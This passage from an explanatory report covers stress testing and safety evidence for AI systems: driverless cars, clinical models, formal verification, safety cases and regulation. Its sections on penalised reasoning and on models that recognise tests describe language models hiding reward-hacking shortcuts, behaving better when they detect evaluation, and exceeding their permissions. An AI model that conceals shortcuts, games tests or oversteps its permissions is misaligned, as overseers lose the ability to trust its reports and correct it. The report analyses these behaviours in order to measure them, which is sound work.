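Unlike an attacker, fog and broken sensors do not adapt to a repair, so the win rates are weak evidence of how often a repaired system would fail in ordinary use. Narrow learning could still cause accidents. A car trained on one layout of traffic cones may fail at another, just as KataGo failed with a larger ring.

### Building in what doctors know

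A developer can also build a rule into the model, so that the rule holds even for untested inputs. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using the records of 85,432 US patients treated for prostate cancer to predict who would be alive ten years after treatment.

The researchers trained their original model, a set of decision trees, on data from 68,345 of these patients. Its predictions were still erratic, and predicted survival sometimes rose as the tumour stage or a blood marker of the disease got worse. The researchers asked five clinicians how each feature should affect survival. They used the answers and further discussion with one clinician to choose nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which a higher value should never increase predicted survival. They then retrained the model with those nine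 rules as constraints.

The models with and without the constraints both had an AUC of 0.77 on 17,087 patients whom neither had seen. The researchers repeated the comparison with smaller training sets of 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random sets of each size. The constraints improved accuracy when models were trained on 100 or 200 patients and made no clear difference with larger sets. Constraints that contradicted the clinicians' knowledge lowered accuracy.

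This repair is more secure than the retraining of KataGo because the model cannot break any of the nine rules, whatever patient it is given. But it still depends on the rules being right. For example, a rule that risk always falls as blood pressure rises would be wrong, because very high blood pressure is dangerous too, and it would recreate a fault of the intensive-care models that Pias and colleagues tested. The new patients came from the same database and the same two years of diagnosis as the training data. The study therefore shows that the constraints did not reduce accuracy for those patients, but not that the model would do better at another hospital or improve anyone's treatment.

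Vallon and colleagues also explored whether doctors could correct such a model through feedback, as people do when they train chatbots by choosing the better of two answers. For each of 36 patients, six clinicians each saw SHAP charts from a constrained and an unconstrained model and chose the better prediction. The more the two charts differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the constrained model (p = 0.031). The researchers didn't retrain a model on these choices, so this shows only that doctors can sometimes recognise the better-behaved model.

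### Fallbacks, narrower limits and withheld releases

A fallback passes control to a simpler method or a person when the AI may be wrong. It can protect against new failures only if something detects them. The safety check in Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's power-grid simulations had access to the true state of the grid, and Jabbour and colleagues used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold from clinicians. So neither study shows how well a fallback would work when detection is imperfect.

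Narrowing the operational design domain is quicker. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in Waymo's driverless taxis, which on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they could not safely cross. While Waymo worked on a permanent repair, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. NHTSA also reported that after Waymo's cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving while it developed new software.

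Such a limit can prevent untested variations of a failure, but only if the system can tell when the limit applies. The car can use a map to identify freeways, but a road can flood even when the forecast was dry. The limit also does not fix the software fault, so the danger returns if the company lifts the limit too early. Passengers may take the same trip on city streets instead, so a full comparison would have to include crashes there.

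Developers can also withhold a system. For example, if a language model deceives its testers in the last tests before release, the developer can wait and release a later version that passes. Withholding the first version protects users from any harm it would have caused, but nobody can measure how much harm was prevented.

### How a penalty can hide a fault

A repair can also remove the signs of a fault without fixing it. During training, models sometimes take shortcuts, such as passing a check without doing the task. A language model may mention the shortcut in its written reasoning, so a developer might penalise any reasoning that mentions one.

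A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in a set of tasks before the penalty and mentions 90 of them. After the penalty, it takes 80 in the same tasks and mentions 40. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by 56%, but total shortcuts have fallen by only 20%. A person who looks for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would miss one in ten before the penalty and half of them after it.

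The rounding defence against calculated attacks had a similar effect. It removed the gradient the tester was using, but the model could still miss the disease. In both cases, the repair fixed some failures but also stopped the test from working. To find out what has really changed, a tester needs evidence that the repair did not affect. For shortcuts, the tester could check the finished work to see whether the model did the task.

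### A school-bus repair on real roads

Waymo's experience with school buses shows how hard it is to judge a repair after release. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop, then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025.

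The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which a student was still in the road. The Robot Report noted that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, is examining further incidents that occurred in Austin in January 2026.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

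The repair may have reduced violations even though most incidents came after it. If a fleet committed 10 violations in the three months before a repair and 15 in the nine months after it, while the number of cars doubled, the monthly rate per car would have fallen by 75%. To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. The later violations prove that the repair was incomplete, and that whatever tests Waymo ran before declaring it finished had missed some of the situations in which it failed.

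Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* that developers should keep stress-testing systems after release, because the world changes and a single test goes out of date. They call severe surprises inevitable and support this with a theorem that, in any setting with at least three states and two steps, some mistaken picture of the world makes a disastrous plan look best. The theorem shows that such mistakes are possible, not that every system will make one. Their advice to keep testing doesn't depend on surprises being inevitable, since both KataGo and Waymo's cars failed again after repairs that had seemed complete.

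### Waymo's crash record and its recalls

The best evidence that an AI system is safe in use comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The reduction ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

The human figure is adjusted for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, it would be about 2.56, and the reduction would still be 74%. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

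An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a similar result for an earlier period. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds. The 68% figure is based on only 64 Waymo crashes and varies by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

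Yet Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay out of closed freeway construction zones, a task most drivers find simple. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into these zones in Arizona and California that spring, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after a series of similar incidents, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

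Waymo then issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other after a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic and something briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had completed a software update for the second fault but was still working on one for the first. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled cars at 4,488. Cars had entered closed lanes 11 times before the closed-lane recall, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

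A low crash rate on city streets is compatible with a serious weakness in freeway construction zones, because the two records measure different things. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so they add nothing to its injury-crash rate. Its human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where these incidents happened.

Neither record isolates the effect of stress testing. The crash comparison sets Waymo's cars against human drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or distracted. The cars have different sensors and never lose concentration, and Waymo chooses where they operate. Any of these could account for much of the 82%. Measuring what testing contributed would require comparing Waymo's cars with otherwise identical cars that had been stress-tested less, and no such fleet exists.

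The number of recalls can't show that testing is useless, because recalls leave out the failures that engineers found and repaired before release. They include only failures that testing missed or that repairs did not cure. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly may also issue more recalls than a careless one.

### What would link testing to fewer accidents

To find out whether stress testing and repair make systems safer, researchers would need to compare two groups of similar systems, one of which gets more testing and repair. Ideally, they would assign systems to the groups at random, because more careful companies might both test more and have fewer accidents for other reasons. They would also need to record which faults the developers already knew about. For example, the ACAS X teams were already working on the coordination fault that adaptive stress testing found,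 so researchers couldn't count that repair as a result of the search.

The study would have to count accidents per mile or per patient, with the same reporting rules for both groups, and it would have to be very large. If r₁ and r₂ are the accident rates per million miles in the two groups, the number of miles that each group has to drive, in millions, is roughly

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose the group with less testing has Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If extra testing halves that rate, each group has to drive about 70 million miles. If it lowers the rate by a fifth, each needs about 527 million, nearly twice the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026.

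A company could learn more quickly by comparing hazards instead of fleets. It might list 40 hazards, such as closed lanes, stopped school buses and flooded roads, and choose 20 at random for intensive testing and repair. It would measure how many times its cars mishandled each hazard per thousand encounters. The same cars would face all 40 hazards, so differences in sensors, routes and weather would matter much less.

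This design has limits too. No company should delay work on a hazard it knows is deadly, so those hazards would have to stay out of the draw. A repair for one hazard might also help with another, which would make the testing look less useful than it was. The researchers would still have to establish how often each kind of mistake leads to a crash, because fewer mistakes don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. Waymo's cars, for example, entered closed lanes without hurting anyone.

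## What a passed test proves

A run of trials without a failure is evidence that failures are rare. A tester can calculate how rare if the trials are independent and represent ordinary use.

### The bound from a clean run

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

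(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about 3 million uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, and the tester needs about 4.7 million uses.

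The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the test results reasonably well, not an estimate of the true rate. A perfect system and one that fails once in 1,000 uses are hard to tell apart after 300 trials, because the imperfect system has a 74% chance of passing them all.

Similar trials provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. An hour of video from a car contains about 100,000 frames, but they show the same few streets in the same weather. A system that handles all of them correctly has passed something closer to one trial than to 100,000.

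### How many miles prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for RAND, a US research organisation. For every 100 million miles driven in the US in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The table shows how far driverless cars would have to travel to answer three questions about each rate with 95% confidence.

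| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the cars' rate no higher than the human rate, if they have no failures at all? | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the cars' rate, to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the cars' rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower? | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

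The figure of about 275 million miles comes from dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million, as in the formula above. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The second row requires far more driving because the cars have to fail enough times to measure the rate. With x deaths, the margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. The distance in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% safer than people, the same test would take 215 billion miles.

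Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Treating it as uncertain would increase the distances further. They concluded that test drives alone cannot show in advance that a car is safe enough, and that some uncertainty will remain even with simulations and other methods.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles by June 2026 are more than enough to compare injuries, but slightly short of the smallest figure for deaths. Waymo also changed its software during those miles. Strictly, the mileage count restarts with each new version, unless engineers can argue that the change could not have made the car more dangerous.

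### Why hard cases don't fit the formula

Stress testers choose hard cases, so their tests do not represent ordinary use. Suppose 1% of a car's journeys take place in fog. A tester runs 2,970 journeys in fog and 30 in clear weather, and the car completes all 3,000 safely. The formula's 0.1% bound on the failure rate does not apply to ordinary driving, because a car that fails on 5% of clear journeys still has a 21% chance of passing all 30 clear tests. On the road, that car would fail on almost 5% of its journeys, about 50 times the bound.

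A car that copes with fog will usually cope with clear weather too, but this is an assumption that testing in fog doesn't check.

The tester can avoid the assumption by calculating a bound for each condition and averaging the bounds, weighted by how common each condition is in use. With 3,000 crash-free journeys in each kind of weather, both bounds are about 0.1%, and so is their weighted average. Importance sampling makes a similar correction case by case, but it also requires knowing the probability with which the tester chose each case. An adaptive search, which picks each case based on earlier ones, often has no record of these probabilities, and its failure to find a crash then gives no bound.

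### Stressors that nobody listed

No weighting can correct for a condition that is missing from the tests, because nobody has measured how the system behaves in it. However, records of ordinary use can show how often new conditions arise. If s conditions appear exactly once in n recorded cases, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case brings a new condition is s/n.

Suppose engineers sort 10,000 journeys by a self-driving car according to the strangest thing that happened on each, and 40 kinds of event appear only once. About one journey in 250 will bring something that is not on their list. To claim fewer than one failure in a million journeys, they would have to show that the car fails in fewer than one in 4,000 of these unlisted events. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers sort the events, and it covers only the places and seasons in the records. It still gives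 them reason to doubt a very low failure rate derived from a fixed list of hazards.

### Tuning a system to a known test

The 3/n bound also requires that the developer did not use the test to choose the system. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each of which fails on 1% of cases, and runs each on a 300-case test. Any one version has a 4.9% chance of showing no failures. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one version shows no failures is 1 − 0.951²⁰, or about 63%. If the developer releases that version and reports with 95% confidence that it fails on less than 1% of cases, the stated confidence is wrong, even though nobody cheated.

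The remedy is to test the finished system once on cases that were not used to develop it, and to test it again on new cases after any repair.

With language models, test questions can also get into the training data, which is called contamination. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but that score alone could not rule out contamination. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra still did far better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its lead.

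*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference with participants from 11 countries, recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers have less chance to game them. However, outside researchers can't check whether a secret test is any good. One compromise is to publish the method and some sample cases, and keep the rest hidden.

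### Models that recognise a test

Even a secret test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. Details in the scenario, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, may reveal the test to a language model. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the result shows only how it behaves when it detects a test.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of test cases as tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate in the test is 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. If it takes every case in ordinary use to be real, its failure rate there is 5%, ten times as high. Running more test cases of the same kind would only make the 0.5% estimate more precise.

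OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would exceed their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the released product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the result together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and the evidence that the model was aware of being tested. Such awareness does not necessarily explain the large difference between the two models.

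OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. OpenAI does not consider this harmful in itself, but notes that a model must be able to do it before it can evade its monitors. Researchers detect it mainly by reading the model's written reasoning. The model may stop writing such thoughts down as training continues, so a count of written remarks may understate how often it recognises a test. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of such recognition, so the problem has persisted as models have improved.

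Even if a model recognises that it is being tested, that doesn't prove it behaves differently when nobody is testing it. To find out, testers can build cases from real work, remove details that look artificial, and compare the results with a sample of the model's behaviour after release. If failures are much more common in the sample, the earlier pass was poor evidence of how the model behaves in use.

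This concern hardly applies to a narrow system such as a skin-cancer classifier, which receives only a photograph and has no information about tests or their consequences. People can program a narrow system to recognise a test, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A narrow system can also respond to accidental differences between a test and ordinary use, as NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models may have done with the simulator's graphics. In such cases the tester has to check whether the test is realistic, but does not have to suspect the system of acting strategically.

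### Proofs that cover every input in a set

Formal verification proves mathematically that no input in a specified set causes a specified failure, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. The proof therefore covers even inputs in the set that no tester would have thought of.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Engineers built a prototype that stores its advice in 45 small neural networks. Each network receives five numbers describing the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible instructions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Each network has 300 internal units and about 13,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters.

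In 2017, researchers at Stanford University published Reluplex, a program that can prove statements about neural networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. It proved that most of the networks never answer "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. It also found an input for which one network broke a different rule. Unless it runs out of time, such a program returns either a proof or an input that breaks the rule.

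Each unit in these networks calculates a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off or passes z on unchanged. Once the set of off units is fixed, the rest of the network is linear, and a program can use ordinary algebra to determine whether a failure is possible. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10⁹⁰, so the program has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

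A network with two units shows how a program can prove a limit on a network's output. The inputs a and b lie between 0 and 1, the units are u = max(0, a − b) and v = max(0, b − a), and the output is u + v. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate limits only proves that the output is at most 2. The program therefore splits the problem into two cases. If a is at least b, then v is 0 and the output is a − b, which is at most 1. If a is less than b, then u is 0 and the output is b − a, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the proof is complete.

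The number of splits can double with each unit whose state is uncertain. Wide sets of inputs leave more units uncertain, so they are harder to verify than narrow ones. Current tools can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, and in a few cases over a hundred million, but usually only for very small changes to one picture at a time. The largest language models have thousands of times as many parameters. There is also no mathematical definition of a harmful answer that a program could use to prove that a model never gives one.

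The ACAS Xu proof covers only the network. If a faulty sensor reports that an aircraft 1 kilometre away is 10 kilometres away, the drone can crash even if the network gives the right answer for 10 kilometres. The coordination fault in ACAS X arose from messages between three aircraft, so a proof about one network's advice would not have revealed it. Some proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but the onboard computer rounds its numbers.

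The rule itself may also be wrong. Song and colleagues distinguish verification, checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, checking whether they built the right system. Proving that a system follows a rule is verification. An engineer who proves that a drone always turns left in some situation still has to show that turning left is safe there.

For pictures, even the set of inputs is hard to define. An engineer can define the set of all pictures within eight brightness levels of one photograph, but not the set of all pictures of a pedestrian. A tool may prove that a classifier is safe around each of 1,000 photographs, but those proofs don't cover new photographs. To estimate how often the classifier is safe around new ones, the engineer still has to use sampling and the 3/n bound.

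### When several systems pass

Systems that share a weakness can miss the same dangerous cases, so passes by several systems may not be separate pieces of evidence, and one system may not catch another's errors. Suppose two systems each miss 1% of dangerous cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case once in 10,000. But if half of each system's misses come from a shared weakness, both miss about one case in 200, which is 50 times as often.

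*The AI Resilience Challenge*, which the University of St. Gallen and Zurich Insurance Group published in November 2026, is about this kind of risk. It distinguishes concentration from correlation, according to *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026). Concentration means that many organisations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one breakdown affects them all. The researchers' example is the faulty security update that disabled about 8.5 million computers in 2024, although AI did not cause it. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, design or decision rules.

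Correlated errors are harder to notice because the systems keep running while making similar wrong decisions, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out. The pattern may become visible only when complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits accumulate at several companies.

Shared data can spoil a test in the same way. Suppose three companies train skin-cancer classifiers on one public image collection in which doctors had drawn ink around most of the cancers. If the test pictures come from the same collection, all three classifiers may pass by detecting ink, and all three may miss cancers at a clinic where doctors don't mark them. A regulator would therefore learn little more from three passes than from one.

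The St. Gallen and Zurich researchers based their work on 50 interviews, 36 of them with executives at Zurich, which has a commercial interest in how companies view these risks. Their framework sorts risks by how well people understand them and how far losses could spread. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that it provides no failure probabilities, so it supports the warning that shared weaknesses can exist, but not any estimate of how common they are. More direct evidence of shared weaknesses comes from weather forecasting, where AI models tended to make errors on the same record-breaking events.

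The researchers advise companies to trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, and to test whether they can override an AI system, switch to another or keep essential work going without one. A tester can also measure shared failures by running both systems on the same cases. Showing with 95% confidence that both fail together less than once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 representative cases with no joint failure. Testing each system on 300 cases without a failure puts a bound of about 1% on each failure rate, but multiplying the two bounds to get one in 10,000 assumes that the systems fail independently, which is in doubt.

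### Test results in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The developer starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A test result then supports one of the smaller claims rather than showing that the whole system is safe.

The table outlines part of an invented case for a skin-cancer classifier. The overall claim is that a remote clinic can use the classifier to decide which patients a dermatologist should see first.

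| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses fewer than 1% of melanomas at this clinic | No misses in 300 consecutive melanomas | A new camera or a different mix of patients |
| Rotation and lighting do not change its verdict | Stress tests on new photographs | A kind of damage that nobody tested |
| It refers unfamiliar pictures to a doctor | Tests with other diseases and cameras | Unfamiliar pictures that resemble ordinary ones |
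| Doctors correct its remaining errors | A trial with planted errors | Doctors who become less alert over time |

The evidence for the first step can be hard to collect. If one patient in 50 has a melanoma, the clinic has to examine about 15,000 patients to find 300 cases. The last column lists what to watch for after the clinic starts using the system, so if it buys a new camera, it knows which step to test again.

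A failed stress test counts against a step in the argument, and the developer has to respond, for example by repairing the system, excluding the tested condition from its stated use, or showing that the condition is too rare to matter. Sorting failures by whether they threaten a step in the argument makes a long list easier to act on.

Doubts about the separate steps add up. If each of the four steps has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 20%. The possibility of an error in the argument also limits how low a failure rate anyone can justify. Suppose a developer calculates a rate of one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation rests on a false assumption and the true rate is one in 1,000. The average rate is then about 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake.

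Critics of safety cases object that developers write them to support a conclusion they already hold. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft type had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe and had missed serious dangers. A reviewer who does not work for the developer can guard against this by looking for evidence that would refute each step of the argument, and stress tests are one of the best ways to find it.

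## Who requires stress tests, and what they must show

Most rules for high-risk AI require some testing, but very few specify how severe it must be. Usually the developer chooses the conditions and decides what counts as a pass. The clearest exception is a UN regulation on automated driving, which includes a formula for determining which collisions a car must avoid.

### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products or has a use listed in the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a product and credit scoring as an example of a listed use.

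The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must test it before release. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It must set these before testing, so that it can't lower a threshold after seeing the results. But the article contains no figures, so one maker of skin-cancer classifiers could let its system miss 1% of melanomas and another 5%, if each could defend its figure as appropriate.

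Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and as much resilience as possible to faults and errors in the system or its surroundings. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data. A provider could hardly comply by testing only on ordinary data, but the Act doesn't list which faults or attacks to try, and the Commission only has to encourage the development of benchmarks. In its compliance checklist, also titled *Article 15*, the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS interprets the article as requiring reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions, though a report on a very mild test might satisfy this reading. Owotogbe and colleagues note that breaches can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is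 higher.

The Act also sets out what providers must tell deployers, the hospitals, banks and other organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy and robustness that the provider tested, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. A clinic should therefore learn from the instructions if a classifier does badly with one make of camera. According to Statewatch's *Annex II*, providers must also enter the instructions for the listed uses in an EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement and migration. This should let the public see some test results, but not the full reports.

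The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", any technical means of explaining the system's output. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, someone refused a loan on the basis of an AI system's output has the right to ask the bank to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover products such as surgical robots. Article 86 requires the explanation to be "meaningful". An explanation that gave the wrong reason for a refusal would hardly meet that requirement, but neither article requires anyone to test whether explanations are faithful.

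The Act's rules on human oversight have a similar gap. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to detect anomalies and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since errors planted in ChatGPT's advice misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically. A provider could run a similar test before release, but the Act doesn't require it.

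### Postponed dates and missing standards

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 9 and 13 to 15 do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for the listed uses in August 2026. Because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* shows that the wording of the robustness duty has not changed.

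A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The others are still in development, so providers have no harmonised standard for robustness.

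Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. If a provider has put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage major repairs. A company that discovered a serious weakness in 2029 might choose a small patch over a redesign, because the redesign would trigger the full set of duties.

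The Act's testing duties do not apply directly to vehicles or, since July 2026, to machinery. The Commission must instead build similar requirements into the laws for those sectors. By August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection and can replace parts of the Act. The medical device law is one of these, so the duties for medical AI could still be reduced.

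### Driving

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. The manufacturer identifies conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, tests the car in them, and searches for conditions it has not yet thought of. The manufacturer continues until the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion that it sets itself.

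ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in cars. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) points out that manufacturers must trace safety requirements from the whole car down to its AI components, but that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific method for doing so. Tracing them is difficult because a detector's error rate does not translate directly into an accident rate. Missing a pedestrian in one video frame is harmless if the detector finds them in the next, but missing the same pedestrian in 20 frames in a row could be fatal. A pass mark based only on the detector's error rate would treat 20 scattered misses and 20 consecutive ones as equally bad.

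Nolte and colleagues, two of whom work for vehicle makers, also argue that much of the difficulty comes from the open road rather than from AI, since a conventional program would meet unforeseen situations too. They therefore want companies to monitor their cars after release and, in severe cases, take the whole fleet off the road. Both ISO documents are voluntary, but under product laws companies are typically expected to follow the state of the art, so a manufacturer that ignored them would take a legal risk.

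UN Regulation 157 is binding in the countries that apply it. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. In the original version, which took effect in January 2021, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time to collision at that moment is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the car starts to brake after 0.35 seconds and slows by 6 metres per second every second. If the other vehicle is 10 metres per second slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. The car fails if it hits a vehicle that cut in 13 metres ahead, but not if the gap was 10 metres. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

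The manufacturer knows the pass mark, but an approved testing organisation picks the exact speeds and distances for each test, so the manufacturer can't tune the car to one known case.

In January 2026, a working party approved a draft of a broader UN regulation that covers automated driving systems in general. It relies less on set manoeuvres and more on a safety case from the manufacturer, which authorities check through audits, track tests and drives on real roads.

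### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on machine learning that assists or works alongside people such as pilots. A company that wants approval defines the system's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to operate in), shows that the model behaves stably throughout it, and tests the model's robustness in adverse conditions. EASA distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those that a pilot can use during a flight. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications based on this work. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

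Under existing aviation rules, a large passenger aircraft as a whole may have a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through trials alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop. Manufacturers therefore rely on backup systems and analysis of the design to show that an aircraft is safe enough. A stress test of a neural network can add evidence, for example by showing that a monitor detects bad sensor data, but it can't establish the aircraft's failure rate.

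### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and represent the patients, clinics and equipment the device is meant for. It also recommends separate results for subgroups. Such testing would expose failures like those on an unfamiliar retinal camera, but it is less likely to expose failures in rare emergencies, because representative data contain few such emergencies.

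The manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria, which the FDA reviews. The draft also recommends telling users about the device's performance and known limitations, for example in a short summary called a model card. FDA guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it has to persuade the agency another way.

Separate guidance from December 2024 lets a manufacturer get advance approval for planned changes to a model and for the tests each new version must pass. This is a sensible response to underspecification because a retrained model can fail a stress test that the previous version passed.

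### Banking

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run AI-specific stress tests to prepare financial firms for a market shock caused by AI. An ordinary bank stress test uses models to project losses, whereas an AI-specific test would include the failure of models in the scenario. For example, regulators could ask what would happen if trading systems at several firms sold the same assets at once, or if a provider that many banks depend on went offline for three days.

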